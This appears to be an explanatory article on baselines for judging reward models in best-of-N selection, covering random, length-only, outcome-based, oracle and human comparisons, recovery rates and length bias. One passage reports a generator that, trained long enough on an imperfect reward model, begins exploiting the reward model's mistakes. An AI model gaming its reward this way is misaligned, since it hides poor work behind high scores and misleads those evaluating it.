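# Baselines for Judging Whether a Reward Model Helps: Random, Length-Based, Outcome-Based and Human Selection

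## What is a selection experiment, and why does it need comparison points?

A language model samples its responses, so sending it the same prompt five times will usually produce five different responses, some better than others. A reward model is a second model that gives each response a score meant to track its quality or correctness. Generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score is a simple way to get better answers without retraining either model. In a selection experiment, researchers use this procedure to test the reward model. Good selections count in its favour, but how much they should count depends on how good the selections would have been if made from the same responses by a random draw, a rule about length, a vote on the final answer or a person.

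### How the experiment runs

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) formally defines a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Most reward models learn from comparisons. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other. The usual statistical account, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such data can only identify differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt, because each comparison is between responses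 to the same prompt. A score of 0.9 therefore means very little by itself, and an average of such scores over many prompts does not mean much more.

A "verifier" is any model that judges whether a response is correct or good, either a trained reward model or an ordinary language model instructed to act as a judge.

A selection experiment has four steps. First, the researcher samples N responses to a prompt from a language model, the generator. These responses are the candidate pool. Second, a selector, here the reward model, scores each candidate. Third, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Fourth, something other than the selector supplies an evaluation label for that candidate, such as a mark from an answer key or a rating from a person. The first three steps make up best-of-N selection. Because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged, *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes it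 as a way of using more computation when answering, although researchers often list it as a baseline beside training methods.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses six generators and MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. For each problem, it samples 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 responses, keeps the one with the highest final score, and reports the accuracy of the kept responses averaged over the five pool sizes.

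The label has to come from outside because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors candidates whose errors happen to be high. Suppose eight candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will on average be about 1.4 points above the true quality, and with 128 candidates about 2.6 points, though the candidates are no better. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study a judge whose scores vary from call to call and also observe that the top score can rise with N even when every candidate has the same mean. To correct for this with three scores per candidate, they select on two, evaluate the winner on the third, rotate the roles and average the results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the overstatement when the scores are not split. It multiplies the unreliable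 share of the measurement by the spread of the measured values and by a factor that depends on the number of candidates.

Splitting works for a judge that gives a fresh score on every call. A typical reward model returns the same score each time, so scoring a response again repeats any error, and the label has to come from another source. For mathematics, that source can be an answer key. For open-ended prompts, researchers often use other reward models as judges. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the trained models chose among eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and two separate open-source reward models scored the choices. Using separate judges removes errors that only the selector makes, but not biases it shares with the judges, such as a bias toward long answers. As Shah and Li note, a judge's reward can still disagree with what people prefer.

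### Why the selected candidates' score is not enough

Say the label is sound and the selected responses are right 70% of the time. Is the reward model any good? The number cannot tell, because it mixes the skill of the generator, the spread of quality within the pools and the skill of the selector. The relation is simple arithmetic:

selected average = pool average + (share captured × headroom)

The pool average is the expected score of a random pick. Oracle selection always takes the candidate with the best label, and the headroom is the gap between its score and the pool average. A selector's recovery rate is the share of the headroom it captures. Selectors with different recovery rates can get the same final score. For example, a selector scores 70% if the pool average is 70% and it captures none of the headroom, if the pool average is 50% and it captures half of a 40-point headroom, or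 if the pool average is 60% and it captures all of a 10-point headroom.

Headroom depends heavily on the generator and on N. If a generator solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of N tries is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates this as 97% for p = 0.3 and N = 10. A selection accuracy of 70% on such pools would be well below the 97% attainable, but if three problems in ten had no correct candidate, 70% would be the best attainable result. Over a whole benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate will be lower than the average p suggests, since some problems have a p close to zero and more tries hardly help there.

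Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Oracle selection gets 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same top score leaves the choice to chance, which yields about 0.74 on average. The judge contributes nothing to that result, although 0.74 looks respectable on its own. Landesberg adds that this judge could still look accurate across a whole dataset if it gave high scores to all the answers on easy prompts and low scores to all the answers on hard ones. That ability doesn't help with selection, which requires within-prompt signal, the ability to rank candidates for the same prompt.

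The evidence suggests that a reward model's skill as a selector varies with the problems and the generator, so it can't be measured once and carried over to other generators. In the experiments in *Variation in Verification* (2025), verifiers recognised correct responses more reliably on easier problems, and stronger generators made errors that were harder for verifiers to spot. The comparison points therefore have to come from the same pools as the result they are compared with, and a random baseline from another paper with a different generator is of little use.

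### Five solutions to one question

Suppose a generator writes five solutions to a maths question whose correct answer is 15. Lengths are in tokens, the chunks of text (often a short word or part of one) that language models process.

| Solution | Final answer | Length (tokens) | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 400 | 0.6 |
| B | 12 | 350 | 0.7 |
| C | 15 | 300 | 0.9 |
| D | 12 | 700 | 0.3 |
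| E | 15 | 500 | 0.5 |

The reward model picks C, which is correct. A random pick would be correct 40% of the time, because two of the five solutions are correct. A majority vote returns 12, the wrong answer that the other three solutions reached. So far the reward model looks impressive, since it does better than both.

Sorted by score, the solutions are C, B, A, E and D, and their lengths are 300, 350, 400, 500 and 700, so the ranking runs exactly from shortest to longest. A rule that always picks the shortest solution would also have chosen C, and it would agree with the reward model on every smaller pool drawn from these five. This pool therefore cannot show that the reward model's scores depend on the mathematics.

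This order also doesn't prove that the scores depend on length. If scores were unrelated to length, this exact order would occur once in 120 times. That is suspicious, but a competent judge of mathematics might also rank short solutions higher, because muddled solutions tend to run long. The lower ranks count somewhat against that explanation, because B and A are wrong but rank above E, which is right. Of the six pairs that set a correct solution against a wrong one, the reward model orders four correctly. Its success depends entirely on C, without which it would pick B, a wrong answer, while a random pick would still be right one time in four. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) finds more generally that, with imperfect rewards, the answer best-of-N returns can vary a great deal from one draw of candidates to the next. A pool for which the two explanations predict different choices would help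 separate them. For example, the pool could include a sixth solution of 200 tokens that ends in 12. The length rule would pick it, while a reward model that follows the mathematics should rank it below C.

Each of the four comparisons rules out a different cheap explanation of a good result.

- A random pick tests whether the reward model's ranking carries any information about quality within these pools.
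- A length-only pick tests whether that information goes beyond what a token counter could supply.
- An outcome-based pick tests whether the reward model adds anything to what the final answers already give away.
- Human selection tests how close the reward model comes to the choices people make, or to the best choice according to human ratings (the human-label oracle).

The random control takes the least work to run and is the easiest to forget. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes it in an exercise on fine-tuning a model on its own best responses. Readers run the training once on responses that the reward model selected and once on responses drawn at random. Lambert concludes that if the reward-selected run does not perform better, either the reward model or the sampled responses give no useful signal on that slice of data.

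### Three meanings of "outcome-based"

The outcome comparison needs some care, because the literature uses the phrase for procedures that have little in common.

One comparison point is a vote, also called self-consistency. The researcher extracts the final answer from every candidate and returns the most frequent one, which is 12 in the pool of five. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes the plain version, with ties broken at random. A vote requires no training or knowledge of the correct answer, only answers that can be matched against each other.

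Another is the outcome reward model, which is trained on solutions marked 1 or 0 according to whether the final answer was right. In the version that Lambert treats as canonical, training copies that mark onto every token of the solution, and the model learns to predict at each token whether the solution will end correctly. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning therefore counts as fully correct. (A process reward model learns from marks on the individual steps.) Scoring a finished solution requires combining the predictions for its tokens, and Lambert lists the mean, the minimum and the product among the options. The choice can affect the ranking. With a prediction of 0.999 at every token, the product is about 0.74 for a solution of 300 tokens and about 0.50 for one of 700, so the product could rank solutions from shortest to longest even when the model's predictions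 are the same at every token.

The remaining sense is a check against the true outcome. Someone who knows that the answer is 15 marks each candidate right or wrong. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) uses "outcome reward" in this sense and describes it as often straightforward for mathematical problems, where the ground truth is generally available. In the pool of five, the check passes C and E, and it cannot be wrong. Selecting with this check is oracle selection, which a reward model can at best equal.

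These differences matter because a reward model might beat the vote, lose to another model trained on outcomes, and be unable to beat the check. Yet some papers blur them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines all three meanings when it describes best-of-N with an outcome reward model as equivalent to self-consistency if the model approximates a correctness check. The pool of five is a counterexample, since a correctness check returns 15 and self-consistency returns 12. They agree only when the most common answer is right. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* uses "outcome-based" even more loosely, for any reward model that scores a completed response, including one trained on human preferences without an answer key. The label "best-of-N" is also ambiguous. *TR-ICRL* describes a best-of-N baseline that uses a process reward model, generates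 16 candidates and then selects the final prediction by majority vote. Readers therefore need to know which procedure produced an "outcome-based" baseline before they can interpret a win over it.

### Selecting and training are different jobs

A reward model that passes all these comparisons can pick well among finished responses. Developers also use the scores from many reward models to train the generator through reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why a selection result should not be used to judge how well a reward model will work for training.

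Their result is reassuring for selection, and it follows almost immediately from the definition of perfect accuracy. A reward model is perfectly accurate if it orders every pair of responses as the true reward does. Its top candidate in any pool is then also the truly best candidate, so no other reward model can do better at best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters, so squeezing the five scores in the table into the range from 0.503 to 0.509, in the same order, would not change any pick.

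Training by policy gradient, the usual reinforcement learning method here, also depends on the gaps between scores. It shifts the generator towards responses that score above its average, so if all the likely responses score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses that the generator tends to produce. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of that variance, however accurate the reward model is. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets most pairs wrong but scores a single good response far above the rest.

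They also tested the claim on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. One of the reward models they trained it with was the ground-truth model with its scores compressed but kept in the same order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.111. The reward models trained in the ordinary way ranked between 59% and 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

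Accuracy still matters in training. When Razin and colleagues trained long enough with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the generator had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

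## How much better than a random pick is the reward model?

The expected score of a random pick equals the pool's average label, so a researcher can compute it without making any random picks. To get the random baseline for a whole test, the researcher averages the labels within each pool and then averages the results over all the prompts. This requires a label for every candidate, including the ones that no selector picked.

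Averaging the labels of all the candidates gives the expected score of a random pick without the noise of drawing one candidate per prompt. On 500 prompts where half of each pool is right, the score from one round of draws has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which is as large as some of the gains researchers report for verifiers.

### Greedy decoding and other models' scores

A generator's ordinary single-answer score may come from greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. The candidates in a pool are sampled randomly, so the greedy answer is usually not one of them and its score is not their average. Suppose a generator solves one problem in 60% of its samples and another in 40%. The random baseline over the two problems is 50%, but greedy decoding could get both right and score 100%. A reward model that picked a correct candidate 80% of the time would then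 look harmful next to the greedy score, even though it beats a random pick by 30 points. The greedy score is still worth reporting because developers can use it to check whether sampling and selecting beats asking once, but it does not measure what the reward model contributes to the selection.

Another model's single-attempt score is even further from a random-pick baseline. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used an off-the-shelf language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a verifier to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. The chosen attempts succeeded on 86.5% of tasks, while GPT-5.5's attempts succeeded 83.1% of the time on average, so the verifier added 3.4 points. Comparing the 86.5% with Claude Mythos's 82.0%, which the paper also lists, gives a lead of 4.5 points, but 1.1 of those points come from GPT-5.5's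 higher average.

### Chance levels on benchmarks

Reward-model benchmarks often supply the candidate responses, so the random baseline depends on the benchmark's format. With one better and one worse response per prompt, guessing scores 50%. Most of *RewardBench 2* uses one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The chance level for the benchmark's overall average is not 25%, because its Ties subset uses a different scoring rule and has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

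The same accuracy therefore means different things in the two formats. A score of 60% is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score on pairs, and almost half of the way on a choice among four. *RewardBench 2* gives the wider range between guessing and a perfect score, and more robust scores near the baseline, as reasons for using four choices. A high average can also include a subset score close to chance. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the second-best model in the paper's main table, averages 76.7% but scores 37.2% on the subset that tests precise instruction following. That is 12 percentage points above guessing, or 16% of the distance to a perfect score.

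### The recovery rate

On a benchmark with exactly one correct response per prompt, a perfect selector scores 100%. Sampled pools are less convenient, because some contain no correct candidate, and the top of the scale has to be the oracle's score:

recovery rate = (selector − random) / (oracle − random)

All three scores are averages over the same pools, and the averaging should come before the division. If all the candidates for a prompt have the same label, a separate rate for that prompt would be zero divided by zero, but with averaging first, the prompt just adds nothing to either difference. A selector that tends to pick bad candidates has a negative rate.

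In *When and How Much to Imagine*, for example, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 150 spatial-reasoning questions about images. For each question, GPT-4o sampled five plans for moving a virtual camera, and a second model rendered what the camera would see. A verifier rated how useful each set of views was, and GPT-4o answered the question using the top-rated set. The candidates here are the sets of views, and the label is whether the final answer was right.

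| Selection rule | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random set of views | 70.0% | 0% |
| Majority vote over the five answers | 75.3% | 29% |
| Verifier | 77.3% | 41% |
| Oracle | 88.0% | 100% |

The verifier gains 7.3 of a possible 18.0 points, or about 41%. For 12% of the questions, none of the five sets led to a correct answer, so no selector could have helped. The verifier beats the vote by three questions.

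The random score may be noisy. Yu and colleagues describe random selection as choosing one of the trajectories. If they drew once per question, the score's standard deviation could be as high as 3 points. The verifier's recovery rate would be 49% if the true pool average were 67%, and 29% if it were 73%. Yu and colleagues report no confidence intervals for this test and advise caution about small differences.

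The table also shows why the baseline has to come from the same pools. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o answers 60.3% of the questions correctly without any imagined views. The verifier appears to add 17 points to that figure, but a randomly chosen set of views would supply 9.7 of them. Even this comparison is less safe than one within the table, because the paper's main results list 69.3% for what appears to be the same GPT-4o procedure that scores 77.3% here.

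### Why a good correlation can hide poor selection

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels over a whole dataset. Landesberg tested how well this check predicts the judge's ability to pick the best response, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The judge, GPT-5, scored four responses to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference labels were scores between 0 and 1 stored with the released responses. Landesberg did not rebuild these labels from human votes, so the results show how well GPT-5 picks the response with the highest reference score, which may not be the one people would choose.

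The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the labels was 0.47 over all 20,000 responses, but choosing the highest-scoring response recovered only 21.0% of the headroom (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

Each score is the average for its prompt plus the response's deviation from that average. The prompt averages accounted for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, but they don't help rank four answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg removed the prompt averages from both the labels and GPT-5's scores, the correlation between the remaining deviations was 0.27.

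These figures also show how little the within-prompt part contributes to the headline number. The overall correlation is the sum of a between-prompt term and a within-prompt term, each weighted by the shares of variance:

overall r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within

The second term is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06. If GPT-5 had been unable to rank responses to the same prompt, and the variances had stayed the same, its recovery rate would have fallen to zero, but the overall correlation would have fallen only from 0.47 to about 0.41.

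The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide, and under ideal conditions it equals the recovery rate. Suppose that for each prompt the labels and scores both follow a normal distribution, in standard units, with a correlation of ρ. A candidate with score s then has an expected label of ρ × s. Since scores and labels have the same distribution, the highest of N scores is on average as far above the mean as the highest of N labels. Picking the candidate with the highest score therefore gains ρ times as much as the oracle gains, for any N.

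For GPT-5 this predicts a recovery rate of 27%, somewhat above the 21.0% observed. Landesberg puts the shortfall down to ties, to extreme values that do not fit a normal distribution, and to noise that may vary with quality. A separate test of five judges on about 500 of the prompts comes close to the ideal relation:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
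| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, the recovery rate is closer to the within-prompt correlation than to the overall correlation, though five judges are too few to establish a general rule. The overall correlation happens to rank the judges correctly here, but it overstates how well each one works as a selector.

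The overall correlation can also rise without any improvement in selection. Landesberg recalibrated the five judges' scores with a function that never reverses their order, and the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while the recovery rate fell by 0.3 points. This is expected because a correction that keeps the scores in order can affect the choice only through ties.

The problem also appeared when Landesberg repeated the analysis with right-or-wrong labels, on 512 mathematics prompts with 32 candidates each. Only 30% of the variance in these labels lay between prompts. The overall correlation (0.38) was closer to the within-prompt correlation (0.30), as expected when prompt averages matter less, but the recovery rate was still only 30%.

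### Ties, and asking for a direct comparison

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 of them. As a result, 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores. The labels tied in only 16.1% of pairs, so GPT-5 often gave equal scores to two responses when the labels rated one higher.

Equal scores could mean that GPT-5 detected no difference between the responses, or that the scores were too coarse to show one. To test this, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the two responses directly in 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed. Direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. On these pairs, it raised the recovery rate from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2%.

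Most of the improvement came from resolving ties. On pairs that were not tied, the two methods had fairly similar accuracy, at 75.2% for separate scores and 81.1% for direct comparison. If a tie counts as half a success, overall accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Had the tie rate stayed the same, the better accuracy on untied pairs would have added only about 2 of those 20 points. The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. When asked to compare these pairs directly, GPT-5 gave a preference on nearly all of them, and its accuracy was 78.5%. It could evidently tell many of these responses apart, but the separate scores did not preserve that information.

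The 61.2% is not a reliable estimate of the typical recovery rate. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one response was deliberately unhelpful, which makes the test easier for both methods. Choosing between two responses is also a different task from choosing among four. In Landesberg's two small tests with four candidates, comparing every pair of candidates directly did worse than scoring each one separately. The recovery rate fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40. Direct comparison did better in a larger best-of-4 analysis, by 51.3% to 20.7%, but almost none of the prompts had a complete set of comparisons. Direct comparison helps when ties are the main problem and the comparisons are accurate enough, but the evidence for pools larger than two is mixed so far.

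Another way to avoid ties is to use the probabilities that a language model judge assigns to each possible score before it writes one down. Kwok and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. In their main comparison on Terminal-Bench V2, written scores tied in 26.7% of pairs, while the weighted averages never tied.

Fewer ties do not always mean better choices. For one pair of attempts that Kwok and colleagues judged 100 times, written scores on a five-point scale favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking each tie with a coin toss would select the correct attempt about 56 times in 100. Weighted averages on the same scale favoured the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. Using a 20-point scale raised the correct attempt's count from 69 to 77. The extra detail therefore carried information, though less than the disappearance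 of 88 ties might suggest. A trained reward model outputs a decimal number and rarely ties, so ties usually don't explain a low recovery rate.

### Mixed pools and the best-generator rule

The recovery rate corrects for the average quality of a pool, but one terrible candidate can still make a mediocre selector look good. Suppose four responses have labels of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and a selector cannot distinguish between them. Its expected score is the pool average of 0.725, and its recovery rate is zero. If the pool gains a fifth response with a label of 0, which the selector always rejects, it still picks at random among the other four and its expected score stays at 0.725. But the pool average drops to 0.58, so the recovery rate rises to 66%.

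This happened in Landesberg's data, with almost the same numbers. The dataset has a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, which the main analysis leaves out. Including those responses raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery rate from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the four serious responses apart. Planted errors in benchmarks may raise scores in a similar way. Some of the wrong responses in *RewardBench 2* come from models that were told to make subtle factual mistakes or were given a slightly altered prompt. On 300 prompts from that benchmark, Landesberg found a recovery rate of 86.7%, compared with 31.8% for mathematics pools of the same size.

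The four serious responses were also a mixture. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model under the same instructions, one came from that model under different instructions, and one came from a 405-billion-parameter model. Developers who use best-of-N more often sample one generator several times. Landesberg tried that arrangement on 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the labels. The recovery rate was 2.2%, although the overall correlation was 0.70. That is too few prompts for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a recovery rate from a mixed pool will carry over to one from a single generator.

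In a mixed pool, a selector can recognise the stronger generator by its style without judging the particular response. A best-generator rule controls for this by always taking the response from the generator with the best average, preferably measured on separate prompts. The rule ignores the content of the candidates but can still beat a random pick by a wide margin. If three generators succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, a random pick succeeds 60% of the time and the rule 80%. If the oracle reaches 90%, a verifier that also scores 80% would have a recovery rate of 67% measured from the random pick, but would do no better than the rule.

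Kwok and colleagues tested a verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each pool held three attempts at fixing an issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. On average 76.1% of the attempts succeeded, which is the success rate expected from a random pick. The best generator, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 76.8% of the issues, the verifier's picks on 78.2%, and the oracle on 84.4%.

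- From the random pick, the recovery rate is (78.2 − 76.1) / (84.4 − 76.1) = 2.1 / 8.3, or about 25%.
- From the best generator, it is (78.2 − 76.8) / (84.4 − 76.8) = 1.4 / 7.6, or about 18%.

The 76.8% is a leaderboard figure, so it may not exactly match the success rate of the attempts in the pools. It is probably close, because the three models' leaderboard figures average 76.1%, the same as the reported pool average. The generators are so evenly matched that always picking the best one gains only 0.7 points over chance, so the choice of baseline changes the conclusion little. The verifier solved seven more issues out of 500 than a fixed choice of generator would have, but it missed most of the possible improvement over either baseline. On Terminal-Bench V2, where all five attempts came from GPT-5.5 and the oracle reached 92.1%, the verifier gained 3.4 of a possible 9.0 points over a random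 pick, or about 38%.

### When the candidates are nearly the same

Even a good reward model can show only a small gain over a random pick, because the best response in the pool may be only slightly better than the average one. If all the responses are equally good, a perfect reward model and a broken one will get the same result.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) ran into this problem in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They trained a small reward model to distinguish demonstration answers by GPT-5.1 from answers by a weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B. It uses eight features, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics and the length. They made one version for adult users and one for children. On new prompts, the reward model scored a random demonstration higher than a random answer from the weaker model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

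The reward model did much less well as a selector. Wiliński and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from GPT-OSS-20B and compared the highest-scoring answer with a random other answer from the same pool. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each pair in both orders, and they counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. In 800 comparisons, the selected answer won 383, lost 275 and tied 142. That is a win rate of 58.2% excluding ties, or 56.8% if each tie counts as half a win.

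Their random control excludes the selected answer, so it differs slightly from the pool average. With N candidates, the selected answer's lead over the average of the others is N / (N − 1) times its lead over the pool average. The difference is under 7% with 16 candidates, so it hardly matters here, but with two candidates it would double the apparent gain.

Wiliński and colleagues found that the candidates varied little, which they call a plausible explanation for the modest result. Another plausible explanation is that the reward model is weak at ranking answers to the same prompt. It learned to tell one model's answers from another's, and the features that separate GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B may be of little use for picking the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. High accuracy on the training task is compatible with either explanation. The win rate is too, because it records how often the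 selected answer was better but not by how much, and there is no oracle score to compare it with.

Labels for all 16 candidates, even on a small share of the prompts, would help show whether the problem is the pool of candidates or the reward model's ranking. If the best candidate is barely better than the average one, even a perfect reward model could do little better than a random pick, and the researchers would need more varied pools to test theirs. If the best candidate is clearly better, the reward model is ranking the candidates poorly.

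## Could the length of the responses explain the gain?

A reward model can beat a random pick without evaluating the content of the responses. People tend to prefer the longer of two answers in open-ended writing, while in long mathematical reasoning the longer attempts at a problem are more often wrong. A reward model that had learned only one of these patterns would still pick better than chance on the matching kind of task. A length-only selector, which always picks the longest candidate or always the shortest, shows how well length alone works as a selection rule. It takes almost no extra computation because the researcher already has the token counts, and it is harder to beat than a random pick whenever length and quality are related.

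### Fixing the rule in advance

Longer responses are better on some tasks and worse on others, so before the test, researchers have to use separate prompts to choose whether the rule picks the longest or the shortest response. If they try both rules on the test prompts and keep the better one, they overstate how well selecting by length works. Suppose length is unrelated to correctness, and half the responses to each of 30 problems are right. Each rule's score then varies around the random baseline with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the better of the two rules scores about 5 points above the baseline on average. With 500 problems, this spurious gain is still more than 1 point.

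Comparing a reward model with the worse of the two length rules, shortest or longest, makes the reward model look better than it is. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. On average, 55.0% of its responses were correct. Picking the shortest response to each problem gave 66.7%, and picking the longest gave 36.7%. A reward model that scored 50% when choosing from the same responses would beat the longest-response rule by about 13 points but do worse than picking at random.

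If very short answers leave things out and very long ones ramble, the strongest length-only rule picks the candidate closest to a target length rather than the shortest or longest. This rule still uses only length, so it is a fair baseline as long as the target is chosen using prompts separate from the test prompts.

### Longer answers in open-ended tasks

The best-known warning about length comes from work on training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions, Stack contains answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, then used it to train a language model of about 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning.

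They also tried to get the same improvement from length alone. One method sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. The other repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − |length / L − 1|, where L is a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a response of 156 tokens earned 1 and one of 78 tokens earned 0.5, whatever they contained. A simulated judge, made up of 12 annotators built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with the starting model's responses on 500 prompts per dataset.

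| Win rate against the starting model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Training on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Training on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |

Training on length alone came within 2 points of training on the learned reward on every dataset. Picking the longest of eight responses helped much less, and its lead over the starting model was statistically significant only on Stack. On WebGPT and RLCD, the responses picked this way were longer than those of the model trained on length but did worse, so the training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model steered the training towards more descriptive answers.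 Without the penalty, length-only training produced even longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD, but its win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

The length rule was competitive on one of the three datasets when selecting among finished responses. The comparison omits the learned reward model's pick from the same eight responses, which would be the most useful row for this question.

Singhal and colleagues also measured how often the longer response in a pair was preferred and how often each reward model ranked pairs correctly, which is closer to a selection test.

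| Accuracy on preference pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always prefer the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

On each dataset, the length rule's lead over guessing is between 44% and 50% of the reward model's lead. These shares are approximate because the two rows may not cover exactly the same pairs. They suggest that the reward models had learned something beyond length, but that comparing them only with guessing would overstate how much by a factor of about two.

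The reward models nevertheless relied heavily on length when they scored responses to the same prompt. Over sets of eight responses, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Based on the squares of these correlations, a linear function of length could predict roughly 52%, 30% and 45% of the variation in scores.

The reward models didn't need to rely on length as much as they did. Singhal and colleagues retrained them with extra pairs, each combining a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Balancing the data, so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, had mixed results. On Stack, the correlation dropped to about zero and accuracy to 61.9%, still well above guessing. On WebGPT,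 accuracy dropped to 52.6%, so the model did little better than guessing once length stopped helping, although some of the loss may come from the data that balancing discards.

### The non-length reward gain

Singhal and colleagues also asked how much of the rise in reward during training came from longer responses. They sorted responses from before and after training by length into bands of 20 tokens. Within each band, they subtracted the average reward before training from the average reward after it. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more responses, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

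Suppose short responses always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If training cuts the share of short responses from 80% to 20%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But the non-length reward gain is zero, because responses of any given length score no better than before.

On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but the non-length gain was only 0.02, about 2% of the total. The non-length share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because training raised the average length on WebGPT from 100 to 230 tokens and few length bands contained many responses from both before and after training. When a stronger penalty kept the average length at 120 tokens, the non-length share was 15%, but the total gain was also much smaller. By either figure, most of the rise in reward on WebGPT came from longer responses. These figures don't show whether the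 responses were better, because they use the reward model's own scores.

### Newer reward models

The reward models in that study were small and date from 2023, but length is still a concern in more recent work. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives it as a leading example of a surface feature that reward models score as if it were quality. Part of the paper's solution is to pair two responses with an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them as a tie. Neither response answers the new question, so the longer one should not score higher. Training on these ties, together with pairs that differ in a real quality such as factuality, raised average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, by up to 5.4%. It also improved best-of-N results. The method targets every surface feature at once, so these results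 don't show how much of the improvement came from reducing length bias.

The unrelated question could also provide a quick test of a finished reward model. If the model still scores the longer response higher well over half the time when neither response is relevant, it favors length regardless of the answer.

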